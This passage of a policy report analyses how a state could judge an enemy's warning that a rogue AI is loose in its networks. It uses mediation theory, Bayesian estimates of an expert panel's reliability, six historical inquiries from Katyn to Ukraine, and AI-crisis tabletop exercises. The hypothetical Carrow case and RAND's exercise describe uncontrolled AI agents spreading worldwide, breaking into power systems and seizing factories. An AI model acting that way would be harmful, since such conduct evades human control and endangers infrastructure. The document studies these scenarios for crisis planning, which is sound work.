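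An opponent with high costs therefore wants to appear to have low costs, because it would then face a smaller demand. It has just as much reason to lie to a mediator whose reports the first state would believe. If the first state would ignore the mediator, the opponent can safely tell the mediator the truth, but doing so has no effect.

A panel that only reads Westria's file is in much the same position as this mediator. It may notice a clumsy forgery, but otherwise it repeats what Westria has told it. Traffic records from a neutral country, or decoys that the panel runs itself, would give it new information to report. Fey and Ramsay describe how the American envoy Robert Gates shared intelligence and war game results with India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis. The information came from neither side and gave both convincing evidence that war would not benefit them.

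Fey and Ramsay distinguish facts that an outsider can investigate, such as how much oil lies under a disputed territory, from a government's private resolve. Outsiders can investigate the traffic leaving Carrow, but Westria's military plans for the 48 hours of the shutdown are more like resolve, because the specialists know little about them beyond what Westria chooses to say.

Research by Burcu Savun, which Fey and Ramsay report, suggests that mediation is much more likely to succeed when the mediator has independent information. The predicted chance of success was 1.4% with no such information, 6% with a low level, 18% with a medium level and 40% with a high level. But Savun used embassies, trade and alliances to measure information, and these also give a mediator influence, which may explain some of the difference.

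Researchers also disagree about the evidence on mediation. Rauchhaus found that mediation meant to supply missing information was highly effective. Fey and Ramsay reanalysed the same disputes, separated information mediation from other kinds, and found that information mediation had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. The result evidently depends on how researchers classify the cases.

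### Mediators who can keep a secret

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, are more optimistic about mediators with no information of their own. Their mediator meets each side privately and does not reveal everything. Their result differs from Fey and Ramsay's because their states are uncertain about who would win a war, while Fey and Ramsay's are uncertain about its costs.

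Suppose two states are disputing a prize, and war would destroy a fifth of it. A strong state would expect 60% of the original prize from fighting a weak opponent, but only 40% from fighting another strong one. If it knew its opponent was weak, it would reject an equal split. A mediator can propose an equal split sometimes when one state is strong and the other weak, and sometimes when both are strong. A strong state that receives this proposal does not know which kind of opponent it faces. If it thinks weak and strong opponents are equally likely, it expects 50% from fighting and has no reason to refuse. The weak state therefore has less to fear from admitting its weakness to the mediator.

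Aldany might privately admit to a panel that it had lost control of some agents. The panel could then give Westria the same short statement it would give if Aldany were still searching. Westria would not learn about the loss of control, so Aldany would have more reason to be candid with the panel.

But the mediator in this model must sometimes walk away, even if war follows, because otherwise a weak state could claim to be strong without any risk. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that mediation may lose its advantage if the mediator cannot keep to this rule. Specialists who feared that an AI was spreading would find it very hard to walk away.

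This approach may also fail if the risk of lying is high. *Mediation in Situations of Conflict and Limited Commitment* studies someone who needs another party's information before acting, and finds that a mediator helps only if a conflict of interest is possible but not too likely. Aldany thinks 95% of warnings like Westria's are false, which may well be too high a rate for a mediator to help.

### How far an endorsement should move Aldany

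Suppose 5% of warnings are true, and the panel would endorse 80% of true warnings and 10% of false ones. Out of 1,000 warnings, it would endorse 40 of the 50 true ones and 95 of the 950 false ones. Only 40 of the 135 endorsed warnings, or about 30%, would therefore be true.

If skilled forgery raised the share of false warnings that the panel endorses from 10% to 40%, the panel would endorse 380 false warnings along with the 40 true ones. Only 40 of its 420 endorsed warnings, or about 10%, would be true. The panel would recognise true warnings as well as before, but the likelihood ratio of its endorsement would fall from 8 to 2.

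| False warnings the panel endorses | Chance the warning is true after an endorsement | Chance it is true after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 5% | 5% |

*All rows assume a 5% chance beforehand and a panel that endorses 80% of true warnings.*

The panel could easily give Aldany an error rate that is too low. If it tested its methods on ordinary break-ins by people and scripts, it might wrongly endorse 10% of them. But a dishonest Westria, unlike an ordinary intruder, would be trying to convince the panel that an AI was out of control, and would send only a file it expected to pass. If half of all false warnings came from skilled forgers who succeeded 70% of the time, and the panel endorsed 10% of the rest, it would endorse 40% of false warnings overall.

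The relevant test is therefore a contest against forgers. The panel could give experienced forgers its methods, plenty of time and real AI agents to stage break-ins with. Other people would mix the files from these break-ins with genuine ones, and the panel would have to tell them apart. The test would still underestimate the danger if Westria's intelligence service were better at forgery than the people hired.

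A successful panel might also encourage more lies. If states learned that an endorsement usually led to a shutdown and sent twice as many false warnings as a result, an endorsed warning would have a 17% chance of being true instead of 30%, even if the panel's error rate stayed at 10%.

That 10% rate is also optimistic because 190 of the 950 false warnings in the earlier breakdown involved agents that Aldany runs on purpose. If the panel endorsed 80% of these too, its error rate would be at least 16% even if it detected every forgery.

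If Aldany's commanders establish that nobody authorised the agents, only the 50 true warnings and 760 fabrications remain. After an endorsement, the chance of a rogue AI would then be 34% if the panel endorsed 10% of fabrications, or 12% if it endorsed 40%.

### When a shutdown is worth the cost

Aldany does not need to be certain before it acts. A shutdown pays on average when

chance that the warning is true > cost of the shutdown ÷ loss that the shutdown would avert

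Suppose stopping the trains for 48 hours would cost Aldany $2 billion, and would prevent $10 billion of damage if the rogue AI is real. A shutdown is then justified if Aldany thinks the warning is more than 20% likely to be true (2 ÷ 10). An endorsement at the 10% error rate is enough, since it brings Aldany's belief to 30%, but one at the 40% error rate brings it to only 10%.

In a second case, the AI also threatens Aldany's banks and electricity supply, and a shutdown would prevent $25 billion of damage, so the threshold falls to 8%. Either endorsement is now enough, but Westria's warning alone, at 5%, is not. A weak endorsement can therefore matter when the possible damage is large, but it leaves little margin for error in the estimates.

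The formula counts only the damage that the shutdown would prevent. If the AI had already copied itself abroad and cutting the power would prevent only half the damage, both thresholds would double, to 40% and 16%. Westria could lower them by asking for less, for example by making its request in stages or giving Aldany time to move the train schedules to other computers.

### A true warning can still be a trap

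Even if the AI is real, Westria might attack while the trains are stopped. An endorsement addresses only the doubt about the AI, because evidence about the agents in Carrow reveals almost nothing about Westria's military plans. Fearon's other main explanation for war, besides private information, is that states may be unable to commit to a bargain. Westria may sincerely want the AI stopped and still be unable to resist the opportunity to attack.

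The expected cost of the shutdown should include the risk of attack. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Westria would attack during the shutdown, whether or not the warning was true, and that this would cost Aldany another $6 billion. The expected cost rises from $2 billion to $5 billion. If the shutdown would avert $10 billion of damage, the threshold rises from 20% to 50%, and the endorsement that produced a 30% belief is no longer enough. If an attack would cost $16 billion, the expected cost would equal the damage averted, and Aldany would gain nothing on average even if it were certain that the AI was real. Westria would probably be more likely to attack if it were lying, which would raise the threshold further.

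A third party might be able to vouch for Westria's restraint. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006) examines two sides that could both gain from cooperation but fear that the other will exploit them. The mediator knows something about how trustworthy each side is. A mediator who wants only cooperation will vouch for everyone, so neither side learns anything. In a single encounter, a mediator can reassure both sides only if the mediator cares about the issue, prefers a moderate outcome and does not mind conflict too much.

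*The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005), an earlier version of the work, calls the necessary quality "exploitation aversion", meaning that the mediator would rather see no deal than see either side abuse one. Specialists who desperately wanted the AI switched off would lack this quality, because they might accept a high risk to Aldany in return for a shutdown.

The same paper shows that a mediator who favours one side can still be honest with that side about the other. This matters in Carrow because Aldany takes most of the risk. A friend of Aldany whose satellites could watch Westria's airfields and troop movements could credibly tell Aldany whether Westria was preparing to attack. That country would be a poor choice of mediator if Westria also had to expose itself, for example by stopping its own trains, because Westria would then need reassurance about Aldany from Aldany's friend.

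A friendly country could still be wrong, and Westria could change its plans after the power went off. Aldany would need a way to restart the trains quickly, which would also reduce the damage from an attack.

### Signals that a liar would not want to send

Westria can make its warning more believable by doing something costly. Fearon explains that the cost has to discourage bluffing states more than sincere ones. States usually try to show resolve by mobilising troops, building weapons, signing alliances, stationing forces abroad or making public commitments that would embarrass them at home if broken. None of these would suit Westria well. Mobilising troops, for example, would make an attack during the shutdown seem more likely.

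Westria could send a more useful signal by shutting down comparable systems of its own for the same 48 hours. Suppose stopping Aldany's trains is worth $4 billion to Westria, whether or not the AI exists, and stopping a real AI is worth another $10 billion. A lying Westria would pay up to $4 billion to persuade Aldany, while an honest one would pay up to $14 billion. If shutting down its own systems costs Westria $6 billion, only an honest Westria would find it worthwhile.

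In practice, Aldany would not know these values exactly. Suppose 90% of honest states and 20% of liars would agree to such a shutdown. Of the warnings endorsed by the panel with the 40% error rate, 40 were true and 380 were false. Keeping only those from states that agree to the shutdown leaves 36 true and 76 false, which raises the chance that the warning is true from about 10% to 32%. This assumes that liars who can fool the panel are no more willing to accept a shutdown than other liars. But a state planning an important offensive might put great effort into the forgery and also accept the shutdown.

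Aldany would have to check that Westria had really given up something valuable. The buildings might contain old equipment, or Westria might have moved the important work elsewhere first. Ideally Westria would switch off the computers that schedule its military trains. This would also make it harder for Westria to attack during the shutdown, so Aldany would have less reason to fear a trap as well as a lie.

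Westria could instead deposit a large sum with a neutral country and forfeit it if inspectors later found no rogue AI in Carrow. An honest Westria would expect to get most or all of its money back, so the deposit could be expensive only for a liar. But Aldany could keep the inspectors out or remove the evidence, so Westria would want Aldany to agree to the inspection before anyone switched off the power.

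A costly signal shows only that Westria believes its own warning, which would still be wrong if Aldany was running the agents on purpose.

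## Neutral experts between enemies in six past inquiries

Outside experts have examined accusations between enemies, sometimes while the fighting continued. Six inquiries between 1943 and 2022 give some idea of how Aldany might treat a panel's finding. None concerned computers, and the two Koreas were not in open combat when the South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank in 2010. But each inquiry produced a technical finding that one side badly wanted to reject.

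### Katyn, 1943: the accused state had a veto

In April 1943, Germany announced that its troops had found mass graves of Polish officers in the Katyn forest, in German-occupied Soviet territory. It accused the Soviet Union of the killings. The charge was true and also excellent propaganda, because it could turn Poland against its Soviet ally.

According to Rule, writing for the Warfare History Network, many Poles in London suspected the Soviet secret police, but few other people were ready to believe Joseph Goebbels, the German propaganda minister. The killers had also used German-made bullets, which seemed to support the Soviet denial. But German companies had sold ammunition to many countries before the war, including the Soviet Union, so the bullets were weak evidence of who fired them, just as a match to an AI model that anyone can download is weak evidence of who ran it.

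The Polish government in exile asked the International Red Cross for an impartial investigation and learned that Germany had made a similar request less than an hour earlier. The Red Cross would act only if all the parties asked, so it needed Soviet agreement. According to US Congress' *The Katyn Forest Massacre*, the report of a later American inquiry, the Red Cross sought Moscow's permission that month and Moscow ignored the request. Researching Katyn's *Initial Red Cross Refusal* (2013) mentions a September 1939 agreement in which belligerents promised to admit investigators to their territory. The Soviet Union was not yet formally at war then and had not signed it.

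The Soviet Union broke off relations with the Polish government on 25 April over its request for an inquiry. An American diplomatic telegram of 1 May, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *1940 Katyn massacre revelations* (1943), reports that Moscow then insisted that the Polish prime minister, Władysław Sikorski, publicly withdraw the request. Sikorski replied that he could not, and suggested a broadcast announcing that his government considered the request to have lapsed.

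Germany meanwhile assembled its own commission of foreign doctors, most of them from countries it occupied or was allied with. According to Zachor Foundation's *Katyn massacre*, they examined bodies at the graves and concluded that the officers had died in the spring of 1940. The date was enough to identify the killers, because German troops did not reach the area until July 1941.

The Soviet Union rejected this finding and later formed a commission under Nikolai Burdenko, a member of its academy of sciences. The commission's full title already attributed the shootings to "the German fascist invaders". Its members included a senior churchman and the head of the Soviet Red Cross, and their presence may have made it look more independent than it was.

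The Soviet Union did not admit responsibility until 1990. The doctors had been right, but anyone who wanted to dismiss their findings could point out who had invited them. Britain and the United States, which needed the Soviet army, did not pursue the accusation.

### Korea, 1952: the hosts supplied the evidence

On 8 May 1951, North Korea told the president of the UN Security Council that the United States had used biological weapons the previous winter. *False Allegations of U.S. Biological Weapons Use during the Korean War* (Leitenberg, 2019) describes the much larger campaign of accusations that North Korea, China and the Soviet Union began in early 1952. American officials repeatedly denied the charge. An inquiry by the Red Cross was unlikely, since China had refused in July 1951 to let it investigate other alleged atrocities in Korea.

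The Soviet-aligned World Peace Council instead organised a commission of scientists, which visited China and North Korea in the summer of 1952. Its best-known member was the British biochemist Joseph Needham. The scientists relied mainly on specimens, laboratory reports and witnesses that their hosts supplied, and concluded that the United States had used biological weapons.

In 1998, Weathersby and Leitenberg published commentaries on Soviet documents that a Japanese newspaper had obtained. One document describes how North Korean officials, with help from Soviet advisers, prepared two false areas of contamination for the commission's visit. Leitenberg's *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* (2016) calls the affair "a grand piece of political theater".

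Somebody copied the documents by hand in a Moscow archive and then typed them, and the editors could not check them against the originals or photocopies. *Twelve Newly Released Soviet-era `Documents'* objects that nobody has disclosed the original source or given an archive reference that would let other scholars find it. Endicott and Hagerman, in *Comment on Milton Leitenberg's article*, argue that Leitenberg has softened his conclusions and now accepts that some questions remain open. According to a review by Powell, the dispute has lasted so long that it has produced a large literature.

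The allegations were probably false. The accusers controlled what the commission saw, and the Soviet documents explain how they could have misled it. But the best evidence of fabrication is not conclusive, because its chain of custody is broken.

Travelling to the supposed scene of the attacks did not protect the scientists. The six specialists would be in the same position if Westria invited them to an electricity company, unless they could choose which company to visit, which disks to examine and which employees to question.

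### Iran, 1984: the victim's consent was enough

Iran told the UN on 3 November 1983 that Iraq was using chemical weapons against it. Months of negotiation followed, because Iraq wanted the UN to deal with the war as a whole. In March 1984 the Secretary-General decided he had a duty to establish the facts, and sent four specialists to Iran but not to Iraq. The specialists, from Sweden, Spain, Australia and Switzerland, all held military or defence posts. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General* (1984) sets out their task, which was to find out whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Iran and, if so, of what type and how widely.

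The specialists had six days. On 14 March they reached a site in the war zone, reportedly bombed the day before, and found an unexploded bomb that was leaking. Iranian volunteers removed the fuse and drew off some of the liquid while the specialists watched. The specialists packed the samples themselves. One went to a laboratory in Sweden and two to a laboratory in Switzerland, which kept one in reserve. The Swedish laboratory checked its package for tampering and found none. It reported that the liquid was more than 98% mustard gas, while the Swiss laboratory reported just under 90%.

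The evidence for a second weapon, the nerve agent tabun, was weaker. The day before the specialists left, Iranian officials showed them a liquid that a soldier had reportedly collected from another bomb. The specialists asked to see pieces of the bomb, but the officials said there was not enough time to bring them. Both laboratories identified tabun, but the specialists had only Iran's word that the liquid came from an air attack.

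The patients made this story much more believable, because Iran could have filled a bottle with tabun but would have had to poison its own soldiers to fake their condition. All six soldiers the specialists examined from the reported attack had symptoms of nerve-agent poisoning. One had a blood enzyme level of 470, compared with a normal range of 1,900 to 3,600.

The specialists reported on 21 March, two days after leaving Iran. They concluded unanimously that someone had used both substances in aerial bombs, but said they could not determine the extent of the attacks. They did not name Iraq in their conclusions, although they had recorded statements from Iranian soldiers that the aircraft were Iraqi.

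The finding had some effect on other countries. On 30 March the president of the Security Council issued a note that "strongly condemns" the use of chemical weapons, as quoted in a later Iranian submission to the Council (UN Security Council, 2002). SIPRI (1984), a research institute in Stockholm, considered one attack conclusively verified and reported new export controls on some of the chemicals needed to make the weapons. A version of the institute's study in Iran Chamber Society's *Chemical Warfare In The Iran-Iraq War 1980-1988* adds that the evidence made at least six other Iranian allegations more credible.

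Iraq kept using chemical weapons anyway. *Medical expert reports use of chemical weapons in Iran-Iraq war* describes how, in 1985, one of the four specialists examined Iranian patients in European hospitals and concluded that mustard gas had injured them. The examinations required no access to the battlefield. Another mission, sent to Iran in 1986, did name the culprit. It found that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons on many occasions and were still doing so "on a more intense scale", according to *Iraqi use of chemical weapons 'on many occasions' asserted by specialists*.

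This is probably the best model for the six specialists. The UN missions could confirm an attack without entering Iraq because the bombs had landed in Iran. The specialists could similarly confirm the break-ins without asking Aldany, by examining the damage that Westria complains of in Westria itself. But the machines that Westria wants switched off would still be in Carrow.

### The *Cheonan*, 2010: the victim led the inquiry

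The *Cheonan* sank near the disputed sea border with North Korea on 26 March 2010, and 46 sailors died. South Korea ran the investigation itself, with 50 of its own experts and 24 from the United States, Australia, Britain and Sweden, according to Naval Technology. *Rush to Judgment*, a critique of the inquiry, lists the South Korean members as 22 military experts, 25 people from military-related research institutes and three experts recommended by parliament. Of the foreign countries, only Sweden was not an ally of the United States.

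The team had the wreck and torpedo parts from the seabed, and it ran a test explosion and a computer simulation. On 20 May it announced that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship. DVIDS's *Report Concludes North Korea Sank South Korean Ship* quotes Yoon Duk-yong, a member of the team, as saying that the evidence pointed "overwhelmingly" to a North Korean submarine.

Investigators could tell from the wreck that something had exploded underneath the ship, but not which submarine had been nearby. For that they relied on a separate intelligence group from South Korea, the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. The Swedish experts' participation therefore supports the finding about the explosion better than the finding about who caused it.

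North Korea dismissed the result the same day as a "sheer fabrication", in a statement reposted by Arms Control Wonk (2010). Some critics had no connection with North Korea. Nautilus Institute's *Politics in Command* (2010) criticised South Korea for publishing a five-page statement instead of the full report, rumoured to run to 400 pages. Two professors in the United States alleged that South Korea had fabricated evidence. The Washington Times (2010) reported that the investigators replied in July with more details, including their estimate that the torpedo had exploded 20 to 30 feet down without touching the ship. By then the doubts had spread, and they caused lasting controversy in South Korea.

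The investigators were probably right, but they made their case harder to believe by announcing a culprit before publishing their reasoning. The Security Council condemned the attack in July without naming North Korea as the attacker.

### Khan Shaykhun, 2017: a finding without a visit

On 4 April 2017, poison gas killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, a Syrian town outside government control. The United States blamed the Syrian government and fired missiles at one of its air bases three days later, before any international inquiry had reported.

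The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, sent a fact-finding mission that never entered the town. The OPCW (2017) explained that the mission had to establish only whether someone had used chemical weapons, and that nobody disputed the use of sarin, a nerve agent, or a similar substance. The Syrian government had itself supplied evidence. The director-general decided that a visit would add too little to justify the danger. An OPCW announcement, reproduced by SCM (2017), confirmed the use of sarin and mentioned the Syrian government's samples among the evidence.

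A second body, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, was assigned to identify the culprit. Its *Seventh report* (2017), delivered in October, held Syria responsible, partly on chemical evidence. The investigators compared the sarin with ingredients from the stockpile Syria had surrendered for destruction after joining the treaty in 2013, and found the same telltale impurities in both. They could do this only because a disarmament agreement had already given inspectors reference samples. The six specialists would need something similar to match an intruder to one of Aldany's private models.

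Syria rejected the report and blamed Western pressure. Its foreign ministry also complained that the United States, France and Britain had voted against a Russian and Iranian proposal to send investigators to the town and the air base, according to *Syria rejects report of OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism*. A critique circulated at the United Nations (2017) objected to the lack of a site visit, poor chain of custody and reliance on unidentified witnesses. Russia then used its veto three times in a row to end the joint body, which it had helped to create, according to the Russian International Affairs Council's *The End of OPCW-UN mechanism*.

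The criticism that investigators did not visit the site is partly fair. A visit would have added little to the evidence that sarin was present, since samples from opposing sides of the war both showed it. But investigators could have learned something about how the sarin got there from the crater and the surrounding buildings. Syria and Russia would very likely have rejected the same conclusion even after a visit, but the decision not to go gave them a respectable reason to do so.

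### Ukraine, 2022: the accused invited the inspectors

On 24 October 2022, Russia warned the UN that Ukraine might use radioactive material from two nuclear sites in a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters such material. Western governments called the claim "transparently false" before any inspector had reported, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *No dirty bombs* (2022).

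Ukraine asked the IAEA in writing to inspect. Russian President Vladimir Putin also publicly urged an inspection, according to Interfax's *IAEA inspection finds no sign of unregistered nuclear activity*. By 3 November, ten days after the Russian letter, inspectors had visited three sites. The IAEA (2022) announced that they had received unrestricted access and found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2022) reports that they paid particular attention to shielded rooms and containers that could hold strong radioactive sources.

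Laboratories then analysed the inspectors' samples. IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2023) gives the results. A research institute in Kyiv had traces of nuclear material that matched earlier samples and Ukraine's declarations. A processing plant in Zhovti Vody had only natural uranium, and a factory in Dnipro had no nuclear traces. None of the samples contained high explosives.

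Ukraine had accepted IAEA inspections since 1998 and given the agency wider access since 2006. The agency therefore had trained inspectors, an agreed procedure and old results for comparison. Without these, it would have found traces of nuclear material at a nuclear research institute much harder to interpret.

Russia did not admit to being persuaded. On 15 November its representative in Vienna pointed out that two inspectors had spent only a few hours at the sites, and said Russia would wait for the sample results, according to TASS's *Russia to wait for results of IAEA’s samples taken in Ukraine*. Three days later a deputy foreign minister said there were "probably no grounds to be satisfied" with the agency's work, as quoted by The Jerusalem Post (2022). In December, Bunn (2022) observed in *Russia’s “dirty bomb” disinformation, annotated* that Russian officials were still promoting a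 claim most others had dismissed.

The IAEA's governing board made the inspectors' finding easier to attack. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *IAEA does not find evidence of ‘dirty bombs’ in Ukraine* (2022) reports that the board's resolution of 17 November welcomed their assessment and also called on Russia to stop all its actions at Ukrainian nuclear facilities. A Russian government account then called the resolution unprofessional and beyond the agency's mandate. The six specialists should send Aldany their technical findings in a separate document from any other governments' demands.

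If Aldany were confident that no AI was loose in Carrow, it could invite specialists in, as Ukraine did. But the buildings contain the military train schedule, which the specialists might see. Their findings would also cover only the buildings they inspected, just as inspecting three sites in Ukraine did not prove that there was no dirty bomb elsewhere. And software is easier to remove than radioactive dust, which stays in a room after the source is gone.

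### Evidence that the experts collected themselves

| Inquiry | Who arranged it | Main evidence | Question | Response of the side that lost | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katyn | Germany, the accuser | Bodies at graves under German control | When the officers died, and so who killed them | The Soviet Union rejected it | Poland's main allies took no action |
| Korea | A Soviet-aligned organisation | Specimens and testimony from the accusers | Whether the United States had used germ weapons | The United States rejected it | More accusations, and a dispute that continues |
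| Iran | The UN, at the victim's request | Bombs, patients and two sets of samples | Whether anyone had used chemical weapons | Iraq went on using them | UN condemnation and export controls |
| *Cheonan* | South Korea, the victim | Wreck, torpedo parts and intelligence | Cause and culprit | North Korea rejected it | UN condemnation that named no attacker |
| Khan Shaykhun | The OPCW, then a joint UN body | Samples and testimony from both sides | First the use of gas, then the culprit | Syria and Russia rejected the blame | Russia ended the joint body |
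| Ukraine | The IAEA, at the accused state's request | Three sites and the inspectors' own samples | Whether there was undeclared nuclear activity | Russia, the accuser, was not satisfied | The IAEA's board welcomed it; Russia repeated the claim |

The scientists in Korea had real insects to examine but still went wrong, because they accepted specimens that somebody else had chosen. The two sets of samples from Iran illustrate the problem better, because the same four people handled both. They could vouch for the mustard gas from the bomb onward, but for the tabun only from the moment an Iranian official showed it to them.

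Westria's file is like the tabun, since the specialists would receive logs that somebody else had selected. A disk they copied themselves, at a company they had picked, would be closer to the leaking bomb. They would still have to consider whether Westria had staged the break-in, which would be much easier than staging a hospital full of poisoned soldiers. Khan Shaykhun suggests also looking for facts that appear in evidence from both sides. If Aldany's own records showed the same connections as Westria's logs, neither government could easily claim that the other had invented them.

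Speed is also a problem. In Iran, the first laboratory report was ready four days after the specialists took the sample, and the inspectors in Ukraine reached a provisional finding ten days after the accusation. Both were quick for such inquiries. The *Cheonan* investigation took eight weeks, and the joint OPCW and UN body named a culprit for Khan Shaykhun more than six months after the attack. Copying a log is faster than transporting a mustard gas sample to Sweden, but one day would still be exceptionally short for an inquiry.

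### Confirming the damage or naming the culprit

In 2017 Syria faced two findings about one attack: that somebody had used sarin, and that Syrian forces were responsible. It did not dispute the use of sarin and offered evidence of its own, but it rejected the finding of responsibility. Agreeing about the sarin did Syria little harm, since it could blame its opponents. An accused government can accept a finding about damage without confessing.

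The specialists could use this by reporting in stages. Aldany could accept the statement "AI agents broke into three Westrian electricity companies" without admitting anything, because it only describes damage. "The agents are running in Carrow" is harder to accept, because it points to Aldany. Adding that nobody had ordered the attacks might help, since it would clear Aldany's commanders of starting them. None of the accused governments in these six cases had such an excuse. Aldany would still have to admit that it had lost control of its own machines.

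But a staged report would not be enough by itself, because Aldany could accept the first statement, deny the second and leave the power on. The Iranian case is discouraging because the UN's first finding did not name the culprit, and Iraq kept using chemical weapons.

### Being right and being believed

The experts seem to have been right in five of the six cases and wrong in Korea. But no government is known to have accepted a finding against it at the time, so the experts' accuracy made no visible difference to the enemy's public response.

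Other countries mostly believed what suited their alliances. Britain and the United States ignored a correct finding about Katyn because it came from Germany and implicated an ally. Western governments dismissed Russia's dirty bomb claim before the inspectors had finished, so the inspection confirmed an opinion they already held. After gas killed thousands of people in the Iraqi town of Halabja in 1988, American officials suggested that Iran was partly to blame, although by then the UN had been documenting Iraqi chemical attacks for four years. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* argues that the claim about Iran may have begun as conjecture.

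The 1984 mission to Iran is the best example of an inquiry whose finding may have had an effect. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons four days after receiving the report. But the Council was already under other pressure, since doctors in several countries were treating Iranian casualties and newspapers were writing about them.

Support from other countries could still matter to Aldany. If a neutral state believed the panel, it might cut off network traffic from Carrow or press Westria to promise not to attack during a shutdown, though it could not turn off the machines.

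The enemies' refusals can be read more hopefully. The Soviet government knew who had killed the Polish officers, and the United States knew whether it had dropped infected insects on Korea. Iraq, North Korea and Syria were also in a position to know what their own forces had done. Because these governments were not in doubt, their denials are weak evidence of how a good report would affect a government that was unsure. Aldany's general staff may not know whether an AI is loose in Carrow, and it has a strong interest in finding out.

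The closest historical parallel to Aldany may therefore be the Polish government in exile. Germany, its enemy in the war, had made a terrible claim that might be true. The Polish government suspected a trick but had its own reasons to believe the claim, so it asked a neutral body to find out. The neutral body never gave an answer because it needed permission from a third government, which had strong reasons to refuse. Six specialists who worked only from outside evidence would not need such permission, though they might have less to report.

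### How much six cases can show

People remember these six inquiries because somebody disputed the result, so the six are not a random sample. An inquiry that both sides accept soon stops being news. After the Russian fleet fired on British fishing boats at the Dogger Bank in 1904, for example, Britain and Russia accepted an international commission's report, and Russia paid compensation. The two countries were not at war, which must have helped.

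Six cases, even if chosen at random, would be too few to show that accused governments rarely accept such findings. If governments accepted them 40% of the time, about 5% of random samples of six would contain only refusals (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). The cases are still good evidence that acceptance is not routine.

The six inquiries also did not test the most promising kind of panel. Neither side in any of them formally appointed its own experts to sit with its enemy's, as Westria and Aldany could under the fact-finding commission's method. The cases therefore cannot show whether Kydd is right that a government will listen to bad news from a friend.

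Above all, none of the findings required a belligerent to disable its own systems. Accepting them would have damaged the reputation of the Soviet Union or North Korea, but neither would have had to stop its trains during a war. Iraq came closest to Aldany's position, because the UN wanted it to give up something of military value, and it refused for years. But poison gas helped Iraq fight, whereas an uncontrolled AI might be as dangerous to Aldany as to its enemy.

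## What exercises and response plans say about ordering a shutdown

Officials have practised ordering a shutdown of this kind only in tabletop exercises, where a facilitator describes an invented crisis and the players discuss what they would do.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

The exercise closest to the Carrow case is one that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the players took the roles of the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Each two-hour run had two turns.

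In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

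The four groups had 50 places between them. Current or former American officials filled 17, and analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the rest.

The players' choices depended on whom they blamed. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war, and wanted to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. They wanted a broad coalition that included China if terrorists were responsible, and immediate cooperation with China to lock down networks if a rogue AI was. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so the players wanted to identify the attacker quickly. They also wanted a way to tell whether an attack by an AI was deliberate or accidental. The panel would find that question the hardest to judge from outside evidence.

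This suggests that Aldany would act very differently if it believed Westria's warning. But the exercise did not test whether it would believe the warning, because the players were told that AI agents were responsible by the organisers, not by an enemy that might gain from lying.

The players also identified "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. An Aldanian general might accept some of these without deciding whether the warning was true. Isolating the Carrow buildings would be harder to accept, because it would stop the trains and Aldany has not yet seen any damage of its own.

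In all four runs, players doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown. They wanted to know which systems were most at risk and how to switch off only those. They also wanted a back channel to China, set up before the crisis, and military options to deter China and others from attacking while the United States was distracted. Aldany would have the same problem, since the country whose help it needs is also the one most likely to take advantage of the distraction.

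### Other exercises

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise held in Washington on 8 April 2025. It began with ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. Signs of foreign interference followed, along with a report that China might have developed artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI able to match people at most intellectual work. The exercise was closer to Aldany's position than RAND's was, because the players had to decide whether to believe the intelligence. Some players represented China, but they were attendees at an American symposium. One participant, Peter Huang, concluded: "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual".

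The Institute for Security and Technology ran two such simulations in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2025). The report also describes a July session between leaders of AI laboratories and former senior officials. The laboratory leaders expected the officials to use powerful AI tools decisively, but the officials replied that industry had the expertise and that they did not trust the tools. Aldany could lose hours in the same way if its generals and engineers each waited for the other to decide.

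*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises on a related crisis in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks, so the problem was misuse rather than loss of control. The players had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis and spent time debating what they were facing. They also had to rely on the developer's account of its own model, and acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project.

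The players disagreed about whether to share intelligence on the threat with possible adversaries. Each session involved only one government, and the three countries are allies. No published exercise appears to have had officials from one government warn officials from a rival government about a rogue AI.

### What role-play can show about an enemy

Exercises are good at exposing missing plans. If experienced officials cannot say who has the authority to disconnect a data centre, the government probably has a problem, even if the scenario is artificial.

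These exercises are much weaker evidence of what an enemy's leaders would believe. The RAND players wanted to cooperate with China against a rogue AI, but this does not show whether China would have responded. An American playing a Chinese official relies on an American's knowledge of China, does not face that official's superiors or punishments, and does not know what Chinese intelligence has privately reported. Many of the RAND players also worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, so they may have taken a rogue AI more seriously than a typical general staff would.

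*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) examines whether an AI could play the enemy in a NATO exercise about an Arctic crisis. Using an AI could make exercises cheaper to repeat, but an AI, like a human player, has no access to the enemy leaders' private views.

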